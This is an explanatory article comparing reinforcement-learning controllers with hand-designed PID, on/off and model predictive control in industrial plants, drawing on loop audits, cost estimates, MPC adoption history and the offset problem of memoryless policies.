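# Learned and hand-designed controllers in industrial plants: how they compare, and why operators keep heuristics

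## How a plant is controlled and what a learned controller would change

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps temperatures, pressures, levels and flows in an industrial plant close to chosen values while feed, weather, demand and equipment change. Refineries and paper mills depend on it, as do the boilers, chillers and hot-water networks that serve factories and large buildings. In most plants, an engineer designs each controller by choosing what to measure and which valve or heater should respond, then writing or tuning the rule that connects them. The result is a heuristic controller, whether the rule is a feedback loop, an on/off threshold or an if-then sequence. Operators' habits for running a unit by hand are heuristics too.

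Reinforcement learning (RL) finds the rule by trial and error. An algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, scores the results, and adjusts a function from measurements to actions until the scores stop improving. The resulting function is called a learned controller, or policy.

A hot-water tank can illustrate the difference between hand-designed and learned control. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units and a gas boiler supply the heat, and the tank acts as a buffer between them and the processes that draw it. During production, the water at the top of the tank should be at 70 °C, and the middle must stay between 45 and 85 °C.

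### The control layers

The bottom level of the control hierarchy is the equipment that measures and acts on the process. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists sensors, transmitters, actuators and valves at this level. For the tank, this equipment is a thermometer, a flow meter, a heater and a pump.

Above them, the regulatory layer holds each measurement at its setpoint, or target value. It acts within seconds, as *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes, and mostly uses PID controllers, whose formula is given below. On the tank, one loop might set the heater's power from the temperature, and another might set the pump's speed from the flow. The loops run in the control system, a set of industrial computers (a DCS, or a PLC on smaller plants) that read the sensors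 and drive the equipment.

Plants also use simple logic around their control loops, such as starting the pump before the heater or leaving a boiler off for some minutes after it stops. A selector passes on the largest or smallest of several controller outputs, so that a single fan or valve can handle several limits. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the example of a cow barn with one fan, where carbon dioxide must stay below 1,000 ppm and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. Each limit has its own controller, and the fan runs at half speed when no limit is close. Bad air or heat speeds the fan up through a maximum selector, and cold slows it down through a minimum selector. If they conflict, the last selector before the fan takes priority. Skogestad puts the selector for air quality last and accepts that the barn will get colder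 than 5 °C in a hard frost. He writes that many academics, including himself until about ten years ago, thought that handling changing limits of this kind required a process model and online optimisation. His simulations worked well without either, although he concedes that switching schemes can chatter when measurements are noisy.

Supervisory control chooses setpoints and operating modes and leaves valves and pumps to the loops below. For the tank, it might set the temperature to 75 °C before a busy shift and 60 °C overnight. The supervisory layer has to be slower than the loops it commands. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the upper layer's response time should be at least 4 and preferably 10 times the lower layer's. The minimum is 4 because a loop that approaches a new setpoint exponentially covers 98.2%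 of the distance in four time constants, so the move can be treated as complete. At a ratio of 3 or less, the two layers start to interfere with each other.

A plant may also have real-time optimisation, a program that computes the most profitable setpoints from the cost of feed and energy and the value of the product. Skogestad writes that industry usually has no such layer, which leaves economic decisions to people or the control logic. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* add that manual control is still common. The operator is therefore part of the control system, choosing the setpoints on many units and sometimes the valve positions as well.

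The protective system is separate from the control system. An interlock stops or isolates equipment whatever the controller does; on the tank, it could be a separate switch that cuts power to the heater at 90 °C. It must be able to override any new controller. Laboratories keep similar safeguards. *Improving the Load Flexibility of Stratified Electric Water Heaters* (2023) kept the heater's original mechanical thermostat as a backup against software and communication faults, and the thermostat never engaged during the tests.

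### On/off, PID and MPC on the tank

The temperature $T$ of a well-mixed tank follows an energy balance:

$$m c \frac{dT}{dt} = \eta P - hA\,(T - T_a) - D$$

Here $m$ is the mass of water, $c$ its specific heat, $P$ the heater's electrical power and $\eta$ its efficiency. The tank loses $hA$ watts for each degree above the surrounding temperature $T_a$, and consumers draw heat $D$. *Deadline-Aware, Energy-Efficient Control of Domestic Immersion Hot Water Heaters* (Khan, Pradeep and Brusey, 2026) simulates a small tank with no draw: 50 kg of water, a 6 kW heater at 95% efficiency, a loss of 75 W per degree and a room at 20 °C. This tank loses heat quickly and is far smaller than an industrial one, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

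An on/off rule needs two thresholds. It switches the heater on below 65 °C and off above 75 °C, and leaves it as it is in between. With the figures above, the heater alternates between about 18 minutes on and 9 off. If the thresholds are closer together, the temperature varies less, but the heater switches more often and wears faster. According to Skogestad, the first automatic controllers in the process industry were of this type and replaced operators who had each minded a valve. These controllers made the process oscillate, so plants moved to continuous control during the 1920s.

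A PID controller varies the power smoothly. With the error $e$ defined as setpoint minus measurement, it computes

$$u(t) = K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

where $u$ is the manipulated variable, in this case heater power. Suppose that the setpoint is 70 °C and the tank is at 66 °C. The proportional term responds to the present error of 4 degrees; with $K$ at 1 kW per degree it contributes 4 kW. The integral term accumulates past error and keeps raising the power while the tank is too cold, which removes the lasting offset that the proportional term alone would leave. The derivative term responds to the rate of change, and cuts the power if the temperature is still below 70 °C but climbing fast. (Skogestad notes that process engineers rarely use it.) Once the tank has settled, a heater that can run at part load draws a steady 3.9 kW or so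 and stops cycling.

The engineer tunes three numbers, $K$, $T_i$ and $T_d$, normally without a process model. In a report for the IEEE Control Systems Society, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues (2011) attribute PID's success partly to this and to well-established tuning rules. It also helps that most chemical processes run close to a steady state, where a linear approximation is usually good enough (*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, 2025).

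Neither rule has any information about the next few hours. If a washing line starts at six and electricity becomes expensive at half past five, the tank should be hot by half past five, and a thermostat will not arrange that. Model predictive control (MPC) can. At every sampling time a computer takes the current temperature, uses the energy balance to predict the hours ahead, and solves for the heating schedule with the lowest cost that respects the limits. It applies the first step of the schedule, discards the rest, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. A conventional cost function is

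$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \left[w_1\,(T_k - T_{\text{set}})^2 + w_2\,(\Delta P_k)^2\right]$$

where $w_1$ penalises distance from the setpoint and $w_2$ abrupt changes in power; an economic version puts the energy bill there instead. In most plants that have it, MPC sends setpoints to PID loops. By 2011 one large vendor had reported more than 1,000 installations, according to Craig and colleagues. Outside refining and petrochemicals the method has spread more slowly than its supporters expected around 1990. Skogestad puts the trade plainly: whatever multivariable control gains has to pay for obtaining the process model and keeping it up to date.

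### A learned policy for the tank

RL describes the same tank in four terms. The *state* is the information used to make the decision: temperature, hour, expected demand, energy price, and how long the heater has been running. The *action* is what the controller may change, such as whether the heater is on or off. The *reward* is a number the algorithm receives after each step and tries to maximise. The *policy* maps states to actions and is usually a neural network.

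Ideally, the state contains all past information relevant to the future. Measurements from real tanks leave some of it out. Because hot water floats on cold, the three thermometers in each Darmstadt tank are not enough to determine accurately how much heat the tank holds.

The reward tells the algorithm what the plant's priorities are, and setting it takes some care. In a simulation by Khan and colleagues, a tank has to reach a target temperature at a deadline. They deduct about 0.013 for each two-minute heating step and 0.03 for each degree of error at the deadline. A further heating step therefore increases the total reward only if it brings the final temperature at least 0.4 degrees closer to the target. Changing either number will lead the algorithm to a different policy without triggering an error message.

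Formally, the algorithm searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected discounted reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines the control objective as minimizing expected cost rather than maximizing expected reward, which only changes the sign. The cost is an expected value because the same action can have different results. In the paper's teaching example, a high coolant flow lowers a reactor's temperature with 90% probability and leaves it unchanged with 10% probability.

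The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The Darmstadt controller acts every three minutes, or 480 times a day. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a saving one day ahead counts for less than 1% of the same saving now, so storing heat for tomorrow's expensive hours adds almost nothing to the reward the algorithm maximizes. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a saving one day ahead still counts for 62%.

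Khan and colleagues trained their controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that repeatedly runs the current policy in the simulator, raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected, lowers the others, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Their 2.5 million training steps would have taken nine and a half years on a physical tank, at two minutes a step, with the heater behaving almost at random at the start. This is why nearly everyone trains in a simulator. Once installed, the trained controller only evaluates a function, whereas MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) lists the resulting speed among RL's main benefits.

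A learned controller would normally replace a small part of a plant's control stack. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes four roles for it: tuning the gains of an existing PID loop, replacing the loop, working together with MPC, or generating setpoints and schedules. In practice, the PID loops at the base of the stack stay in place, according to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024).

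Darmstadt fits that description. The policy overwrites the supervisory commands in the PLC, while the local loops still sequence pumps and valves and control temperatures. If the buffer tank's temperature leaves its permitted range, the PLC returns control to the old rules until the temperature recovers. Unlike an interlock, this fallback keeps the plant running. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015) already used a backup controller that could overrule the learned on/off command, and the learning algorithm computed its costs from what the heater actually did.

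### What it would mean to match a heuristic

A claim that RL beats conventional control means little without the baseline, the controller or manual practice that RL was compared with. Khan and colleagues compared PPO with a rule that heats water at full power from the start and then holds it at the target temperature until the deadline. PPO used about 3,230 Wh whatever the deadline. The rule used 4,370 Wh with a one-hour deadline and 10,450 Wh with a three-hour deadline, so PPO's saving grew from 26% to 69%. The saving grew only because the rule kept the water hot for two more hours while the tank lost heat.

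Another heuristic is to wait, then heat without a break so as to finish on time. By the energy balance, heating the tank from 20 to 60 °C takes 17 steps that deliver 190 Wh each, or 3,230 Wh in total. A rule simple enough to write on a label, "heat for the last 34 minutes", would therefore have tied with the neural network. Khan and colleagues mention latest-start rules in their survey of earlier work but did not test one.

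Model predictive control (MPC) is a third option, so a plant that rules out its thermostat could still choose MPC over reinforcement learning. Where nobody has built an MPC controller, a learned controller can be compared with a computed optimum instead. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) did this in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* for a simulated cooling plant with a tank of chilled water. Their learned controller cut the weekly cost by 7.8% compared with the same plant without storage. A simple time-of-day rule saved 3.9%, a tuned rule 6.3%, and a schedule computed with perfect knowledge of load and weather 17.4%. A second training run of the same algorithm saved only 4.0%, less than the tuned rule.

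Even with the baseline named, "match" can refer to average performance, worst-case performance, effort to install or effort to maintain, and a controller may do well on one and badly on another. Most studies report average performance, which is the cost, energy use or temperature error over a long period. RL also optimizes average performance, because its objective is an expectation.

The worst case is the coldest hour or the highest peak in power draw. The learned controller of Zhao and colleagues had a lower weekly cost than either rule, but its highest hourly power draw was 275 kW, against 209 kW under the tuned rule. A site whose grid connection allows 250 kW could therefore use the tuned rule but not the learned controller. Energy totals can also hide failures. Khan and colleagues included all runs in theirs, even any that missed the target temperature.

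Installation effort includes all the work needed before the controller is useful. Training is often quick; Zhao and colleagues needed 9 to 25 minutes on a laptop for each case. The simulator takes more work. In Darmstadt, the engineers calibrated theirs against plant data and still found errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days, with several parameters at the limits of their permitted range. They also had to weigh comfort, wear and cost against each other in a single reward.

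Maintenance begins when the plant changes, for example when a boiler loses efficiency, someone adds a heat pump or a new electricity contract starts. Lademann and colleagues expect that a learned controller may then need an updated simulator, a retrained policy and a new search for training settings. A PID loop may also need attention after these changes, but retuning it means adjusting three numbers, and the technician on site usually knows how.

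## What is installed now, how well it works and what it costs to replace

A learned controller has to beat the one a plant already has. The best-known measurements of installed controllers come from Honeywell, a maker of control systems, and are about 25 years old. They cover which algorithms plants had installed and how well the control loops performed.

### Which controllers plants use

Desborough and Miller reported in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (2002) that 97% of about 11,600 regulatory controllers at 18 refining, chemical and paper sites used PID. PID's share varied little between sites, with a median of 97.7% and a tenth percentile of 94.7%. All other feedback algorithms together made up 0.6% of the controllers at the median site.

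Papers on PID tuning still quote the 97% figure. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) cites it as evidence of PID's position today. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) adds a 1989 Japanese study that found PID in over 90% of loops, but it misdescribes the Honeywell count as a US survey of petrochemicals, power and manufacturing. A newer count would help. Bloor and colleagues still described PID as dominant in the regulatory layer in 2025, and process plants run for decades, so the share has probably not fallen far.

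In March 2018 the Industry Committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its 77 members to rate the practical impact of various control technologies, and 66 replied. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The share of respondents who rated current impact as high was 91% for PID, 62% for MPC and 24% for "intelligent control", a label that usually covers neural networks and fuzzy logic. RL had no category of its own. For future impact, the shares were 85% for MPC, 78% for PID and 59% for intelligent control.

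The 34 respondents with a process-industry background were much less enthusiastic about some advanced methods. Only 9% of them thought that adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as the process changes, had achieved high impact, and half rated its impact as low or none. That is a discouraging precedent for RL, whose supporters promise adaptation as one of its benefits. All these ratings measure impact, which is high for a controller that runs nearly every valve in a refinery even where it works badly.

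### How well the loops work

Desborough and Miller's second set of figures covers 26,000 PID loops from a range of continuous process industries. An algorithm graded each loop by comparing its variability with the lowest that feedback could achieve in theory, checking for oscillation, and allowing for the type of measurement. It rated 16% of the loops excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. Fair and poor loops were generally sluggish or oscillating. The remaining 36% were effectively in open loop. For more than 30% of the recorded time they were in manual mode, where the valve stays at the opening the operator chose, or their output was stuck at a limit.

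Only about a third of the loops were acceptable or better. Some of the open loops did no harm, such as a bypass flow controller that the plant needs only at start-up. But many of those in manual were obsolete or could not run in automatic because of an operating problem. Half of the loops that were not open were also only fair or poor. Honeywell sold a loop-monitoring service, which gave it a commercial interest in finding bad loops, but two independent articles from 1993 had also put the acceptable share at about a third.

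A newer audit, Nash's (2020) *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, found fewer problems, using data from 116 facilities that run his company's monitoring software. In it, 14% of loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode. Judged by how far their tuning was from the recommended range, 20% of loops needed tuning and a further 25% were "fair". About 5% had excessive stiction, where static friction holds the valve stem until enough force builds up and the stem jumps. Nash compares these figures with one of the 1993 articles, by David Ender of the firm Techmation, who reported manual operation above 30% and bad or deliberately slackened tuning at 65%.

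Control has probably improved, though by less than these numbers suggest. Companies that pay for monitoring software are likely to maintain their loops well. Nash also counts a loop as normal if it is in its designated mode, while the Honeywell study counted loops in manual as open even when they were meant to be in manual. His tuning grade measures how far the settings are from the recommended ones, not how much the temperature or flow varies. Even so, 45% of the loops in his data had fair or worse tuning.

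The same company has since enlarged its dataset to tens of thousands of loops at nearly 200 facilities. Rice (2026), in *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, reports that loops staff believed to be healthy were often saturated, in the wrong mode or failing to follow their setpoints. Rice gives no percentages, so the article doesn't show whether loops have improved since 2020.

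He does propose a single score that a plant could use as its own baseline. "Overall controller effectiveness", described in Control Global's *New process metric points way through a haze of KPIs* (2025), combines the time a loop spends in normal mode, the time its output stays within the designed range, and the time the measurement stays close enough to the setpoint. It is modelled on a factory metric that multiplies three such percentages. If the score is calculated the same way, a loop at 90% on each would get 73%. A plant manager can track the score over the years, but an engineer comparing controllers will want the three parts separately, because a learned controller might hold the setpoint more closely but spend more time switched off.

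### Why engineers choose PID

Desborough and Miller give three reasons for PID's dominance. It works very well in the vast majority of applications. It is easy to understand, and it has a large literature and plenty of tuning software. It also comes already programmed in every control system.

The first reason is compatible with their finding that two thirds of loops fell short, because a PID loop can be the right choice and still run badly. Most measurements in a plant respond quickly and with little delay, which suits PID. The faults tend to lie in tuning, valves or the way people operate the unit.

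To set up a PID loop, an engineer picks a ready-made block, connects a measurement and a valve, and enters the tuning. Any other feedback algorithm needs custom logic, which Desborough and Miller estimate could take up to 100 times the effort, not counting documentation, support and troubleshooting. At that upper limit, a loop that takes an hour to set up with PID would take two and a half working weeks. They give no data for the estimate, but the extra programming helps explain why a slightly better algorithm rarely replaces PID in a single loop.

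The control engineers who would do this work are also short of time. The median engineer in the Honeywell survey looked after 289 PID loops, 59 other calculations and five advanced control applications. In a 2,000-hour working year, that leaves less than seven hours per loop, even for someone who does nothing else. Many plants have no dedicated control engineer. Control Engineering's *Performance monitoring and tuning controllers* points out that plants with thousands of loops often aim for control that is more or less satisfactory all the time, rather than control that is optimal for a while and then needs attention.

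The engineer also can't spread the cost of a better controller over many copies. A hard disk maker can put the same algorithm and settings into thousands of identical drives, but two nominally identical paper machines have slightly different dynamics, feedstocks and product grades, so each needs its own commissioning. A policy trained for one furnace would likewise need separate commissioning at the next.

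### What replacement would cost

Most alternatives to PID need a model of the process. Desborough and Miller drew on hundreds of Honeywell projects to put the engineering cost at $250 to $1,000 for each model that relates one input to one output. This covers designing the experiment, disturbing the plant, fitting the model and checking it. For a plant with 1,000 loops, one model per loop would cost between $250,000 and $1 million in prices from around the year 2000. Software, hardware, training and the production lost while engineers push the process away from its best operating point are extra. At these costs, companies had models for far less than 1% of the processes under regulatory control.

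One model per loop also leaves out the effect of each loop on its neighbours. On a unit with 20 inputs and 20 outputs, the 20 direct models would cost $5,000 to $20,000. If every input affected every output, there would be 400 models, costing $100,000 to $400,000. Real units have fewer interactions, but coordinating the loops still means paying to model the interactions that matter.

These prices are only a rough guide to the cost of RL. RL could cost less, because no plant would put all 1,000 loops under a learned controller and some RL methods learn from operating records without an explicit model. It could also cost more, because a training simulator must be accurate in any state the algorithm might explore, while a model from a small plant test only needs to be accurate near normal operation. RL also requires its own design work, and Lademann and colleagues expect production plants to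 pose technical, organisational and economic problems beyond those they met in Darmstadt. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* lists the added engineering and software development among the likely reasons RL is still rare on physical equipment.

Measured figures for that effort are hard to find. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which MPC and RL each controlled a heat pump in an Indiana house for a month. Energy savings were similar, at 18.1% for MPC and 20.9% for RL, with wide margins of error. The paper estimates that the next house would need about four days of instrumentation and commissioning with either method, plus about five days of control work for MPC or two for RL. The totals would be about nine days for MPC and six for RL. Two thirds of the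 time for RL would therefore go on sensors, connections and commissioning, which a better learning algorithm would not shorten.

Those six days are for a team that has already done it once. In the first house, Mulayim and colleagues found their planned RL framework unworkable and had to modify it heavily. Their version also learned from the house's past data, with no simulator. They warn that building a detailed simulator for every building would bring back the engineering bottleneck that RL was supposed to remove. A chemical plant is harder to simulate than a house, and poor control in the first week would do more harm there than leaving a house cold for a few evenings.

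The money a plant has already spent on control loops is not a reason for or against replacing its controllers. Control Global puts a new PID loop at $10,000 to $20,000, including hardware, software and configuration, so a plant with 1,000 loops has spent $10 million to $20 million on them. The sensors and valves included in that figure would work just as well with a learned controller.

Programming costs are also falling. *Spec2Control* (2025) tested a system that uses language models to turn written requirements into logic for a DCS or PLC. The system's overall success rates were 97% or higher across examples from paper, steel, chemical and water-treatment plants. Tools like this could greatly reduce the factor of 100, since it reflects the labour of writing custom logic. But a plant can also use them to get a better heuristic for less money, because the logic they generate includes PID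 loops and ratio control.

### How MPC got in

MPC is the one advanced control method that process plants have adopted widely, and its history suggests what RL would have to do to be adopted too. According to Samad and colleagues, MPC came from industrial practice, not academic theory. It normally adjusts the setpoints of existing PID loops, so a plant could add it without rebuilding those loops and could keep running with it switched off.

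MPC also optimised setpoints, which a single PID loop cannot do. Craig and colleagues describe PID's contribution as mainly technical; a significant economic gain usually requires optimising the setpoints. Suppose a furnace earns more the hotter it runs, up to a limit of 400 °C. An operator watching several units might keep it at 385 °C to be safe. If MPC can predict the temperature well enough to hold 395 °C, the extra earnings pay for the model. Desborough and Miller found that plants used commercial MPC almost exclusively to push units towards their limits, and that MPC projects were about the only ones that justified the cost of dynamic models.

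Even so, MPC remained rare next to PID. Around 2000 there were between 2,000 and 3,000 MPC applications in the world and about three million regulatory controllers in the continuous process industries. Later figures from one large company point the same way. Shah (2019) reports that Saudi Aramco had put performance monitoring on about 15,000 PID loops and 50 MPC applications, or one MPC application for every 300 loops. (A single application may command many loops, so these ratios understate its reach.)

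Installed MPC controllers were not always used effectively. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by tightening their limits. For example, if MPC can vary a tank's temperature setpoint between 60 and 75 °C, it has room to save energy. If the operator narrows the range to between 69 and 71 °C, the program still runs and the screen still shows it as active, but it can barely change the setpoint. In the worst case, only about 40% of installations were working as intended.

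In 1998, customers at eight sites told Honeywell that their MPC problems came mainly from operability and less from tuning or inaccurate models, so better models would not have fixed most of them. Some of the operability problems came from a lack of trust, but others were practical. MPC was seldom suitable for start-up and shutdown, and changes of feed or product could change which limits mattered.

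One such failure happened at BP's Grangemouth refinery, in the hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. BP had installed MPC there in 1994, together with an optimiser that maximised the feed, and upgraded both in 1998 without new plant tests. That year the feed and the product targets changed, and the temperatures in one reactor began to oscillate. The MPC was often stuck at its limits, and the feed optimiser could not run safely. An outside specialist found that four important PID loops were poorly tuned. After retuning them, updating a small fraction of the models and revising some temperature limits, the refinery could turn the optimiser on again, and throughput rose. Because several things changed together, we can't tell how much the PID tuning contributed. But an optimiser that sends setpoints to oscillating loops will work poorly whether it uses MPC or a neural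 network.

### Repair before replacement

People often cite badly performing loops as a reason to install something new. The audits show plenty of room for improvement, but how much that improvement is worth is less certain. Nash cites a British government programme that in 2001 attributed 5–15% of excess energy use to poor use of PID controllers. Desborough and Miller assumed that better upkeep of existing controllers would save only 1%, which they called conservative. That still came to $300 million a year for US process industries. Both estimates are too broad to show what an individual plant would save.

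Plants may be able to get much of the improvement without a new kind of controller. In *Tune Your PID Loops!*, Dhaliwal recalls visiting a newly commissioned plant where the contractor had tuned 10% of the PID loops and left the rest on the control system's default settings. He has since learned that this is quite common. When he asks who looks after tuning at a site, people name various departments or do not know.

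Belli, Bonavita and Rea estimate in *An Integrated Environment for Industrial Control Performance Assessment, Diagnosis and Improvement* that an expert needs two to four hours to check and retune a loop. If a fifth of the loops in a 1,000-loop plant need tuning, as in Nash's audit, the work would take 400 to 800 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $40,000 to $80,000, well below the lowest estimate for modelling the whole plant.

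Belli and colleagues, two of whom worked for ABB, which sells loop-monitoring software, estimate that good tuning has a half-life of six months, and they recommend checking each loop once or twice a year. For 500 loops, they estimate that this takes about ten months of an engineer's time every year. A single PID loop needs little of that time, but a whole plant needs so much that many plants wait for trouble before they tune anything. A learned controller that really adapted by itself would have an advantage if maintaining it took less time than the tuning it replaced.

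Engineers can shorten the list by looking for common causes. One oscillating pressure loop may disturb twenty others through shared pipes and heat exchangers, and retuning it can settle all of them. Such diagnosis is now routine at some large companies. According to Shah, BASF monitors more than 30,000 loops at Ludwigshafen and more than 10,000 at Antwerp.

Neither retuning a controller nor replacing it with a learned one fixes a sticking valve. In the Honeywell data, valve problems accounted for about a third of the fair and poor loops, or roughly one loop in ten overall. At one customer's site, valves stuck because an environmental team had tightened the packing on those that leaked hydrocarbons. Some weeks later, operators complained of sluggish, oscillating loops, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again.

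At the Engen refinery in Durban, most control valves were accessible only during shutdowns every two or three years, so it mattered to pick the right ones to repair. The valves of seven problem loops were all outside the usual specification when tested invasively. But four of the loops turned out to need only tuning, as an expert had concluded from their normal operating data. A plant that had relied on the invasive tests would have overhauled four valves unnecessarily, though seven loops are far too few to support a general rule.

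This order of work also applies to RL trials, which should compare the learned controller with the heuristic after someone has repaired the valve and tuned the loop. Suppose a badly tuned loop wastes 8% of a unit's energy, an afternoon of retuning would save 6%, and a learned controller would save 7%. A trial against the badly tuned loop would show a 7% saving from RL, but RL would save only one percentage point more than retuning.

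RL can also tune PID controllers. Bloor and colleagues train an algorithm on many simulated processes so that it can quickly tune a PID controller for a new process. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* regards PID tuning as a suitable place to try RL, partly because engineers can compare the results with those of existing automatic tuners. Many practitioners and plant managers still distrust controllers that retune themselves online, according to Control Engineering. But if the algorithm only recommends settings, a technician can check them first and restore the old ones if the loop performs worse.

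## Choosing which decisions to give to a learned controller

Once the valves work and the loops are tuned, engineers have to decide how much control to give an RL policy. It can advise the operators, tune the existing PID loops, choose setpoints or recipe parameters, or move the valves itself. Each option lets RL optimise more than the one before, but also gives a bad policy more ways to upset the process.

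### What speaks for each option

Advice is the least intrusive way to use a learned policy. The policy recommends an action and an operator decides whether to enter it, so a plant can try out a policy that nobody trusts yet. On the hot-water tank, it might recommend a setpoint of 75 °C from four o'clock because demand will rise at six. An operator has enough attention to follow a recommendation every half hour but not every three seconds, so advice is impractical for most valves. It fits best where operators already decide by hand, as they do during start-ups and upsets. These events are rare, though, and a simulator fitted to normal operation may predict them badly.

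When RL tunes a PID loop, the algorithm changes only the gains, and the loop still moves the valve. Lawrence's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Maintenance Free Control* contrasts this approach with the usual semi-manual tuning and with replacing the controller altogether. An engineer can restrict the gains to a safe range, which limits the risk. The possible benefit is also limited, because better tuning can hold the temperature closer to a 70 °C setpoint but can't correct the setpoint if 70 °C is the wrong temperature.

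Most of the financial gain comes from choosing setpoints, for the same reason that MPC was profitable, and the PID loops still handle fast disturbances. The control system can also restrict the policy to setpoints that operators already use. If the tank's allowed range is 60 to 75 °C, even a badly trained policy cannot set the temperature to boiling.

Not every setpoint problem needs RL. Bloor and colleagues point out that if a process settles much faster than prices and demand change, each new setpoint is a separate optimisation problem, which simpler methods can solve. RL becomes useful when the process and the economics change on similar timescales, so a decision now affects the choices available later. A heat store with hourly electricity prices meets that condition because heat bought at noon is still available in the evening.

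A policy that moves valves directly has the most freedom, because it can coordinate several valves at once and respond in ways that no PID formula allows. But it has to learn behavior that is built into a PID controller, and its mistakes reach the process within seconds. The case for it is strongest where no automatic controller has worked. ENEOS Materials, for example, chose a distillation column whose valves operators had been adjusting by hand.

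### Badgwell's five requirements

In his talk *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* at AIChE's 2023 spring meeting, Thomas Badgwell proposed that any industrial control technology must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. He assessed deep RL, in which the policy is a neural network, against each of these five requirements.

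Most of these terms have a fairly settled meaning in control engineering, although Badgwell's abstract doesn't define them. An offset-free controller returns the measurement to the setpoint after a lasting disturbance. Nominal stability means that the loop settles as long as the process behaves as its model predicts. Consistency presumably means that the same situation produces the same response, and flexibility that the controller keeps working when a limit changes or a valve goes out of service. "Intelligent" is the vaguest of the five, but it probably means that the controller makes good use of what is known about the process.

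Badgwell concluded that deep RL is unlikely to replace PID or MPC. He thought it might help to manage them by tuning controllers, advising operators during upsets and transitions, and handling plant-wide disturbances such as weather and the daily temperature cycle. He cites a 2021 patent on tuning PID controllers with deep RL, on which he is the first inventor. His experience with RL makes his scepticism about replacement more credible, though the patent also gives him a stake in using RL for tuning.

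RL researchers largely accept the diagnosis. Bloor and colleagues concede that standard RL doesn't by itself provide offset-free tracking or guarantee stability, and they call for hybrids of RL and established control theory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers* (2021), Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues had already recommended starting with hybrids because industry has invested so much in PID and MPC.

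Some researchers have tried to remove a learned policy's deficiencies while leaving it in direct control. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022) tried to remove offset in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*. Their results suggest that RL can do this in practice, though they had more trouble with consistency.

### Where the offset comes from

Suppose that a temperature responds to the controller and to a disturbance as follows:

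$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + u + d$$

Here $y$ is the distance from the setpoint, $u$ the controller's output, $d$ the disturbance and $\tau$ the time constant. The process has a gain of 1, so one extra unit of $u$ eventually raises $y$ by one unit. Let the policy be $u = -4y$, which pushes back four times as hard as the error it sees. A constant disturbance of 5 units then arrives. When the temperature has settled, $dy/dt$ is zero and

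$$0 = -y - 4y + 5, \qquad y = \frac{5}{1+4} = 1$$

Without control the error would have been 5 units, so the policy removes most of it. To cancel the disturbance completely, $u$ would have to be −5, but the policy's output is zero when the error is zero. A higher gain reduces the error to 0.5 at a gain of 9 and to 0.1 at a gain of 49. In a real process with delays, a gain that high would probably make the loop oscillate.

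A neural network is more flexible than $u=-4y$, but it has the same problem if its only input is the current error, because it gives the same output whenever the error is the same. Training with a disturbance of 5 might train it to output −5 at zero error, which removes the offset. If the disturbance later grows to 8 and the policy still responds with a gain of 4 around that point, the temperature settles 0.6 units too high. Measuring the disturbance would help, but plants can't measure every disturbance.

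Adding the integral term of a PID controller solves this, because the term has a memory:

$$u = -4y - k\int_0^t y(s)\,ds, \qquad k>0$$

As long as $y$ is above zero, the integral keeps growing and $u$ keeps falling. The output can settle only when $y$ is exactly zero, and by then the integral term has reached −5. If the disturbance changes to 8, the term moves to −8 without anyone measuring the change. This works if the loop is stable and the heater or valve has enough capacity left.

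### Adding integral action to a policy

The simplest way to remove steady offset is to compute the accumulated error outside the network. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), a study of a fusion device, the policy can receive this error as an extra measurement, or the controller can add a small correction based on it to the policy's voltage. Adding the correction is safer because a fixed integral term gives zero offset in any stable loop, whatever the network has learned, whereas a network that receives the accumulated error may respond to it incorrectly.

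Others change the reward. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) adds an integral term, so that small errors are penalised heavily if they last. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), the reward is the negative of the objective function that a classical controller with integral action minimises, which includes accumulated error. This makes the comparison fair, since both controllers optimise the same objective. However, the reward affects a policy only during training, and a policy without memory still can't respond correctly to every unmeasured disturbance. Weber and colleagues likewise argue that reward design alone is not enough.

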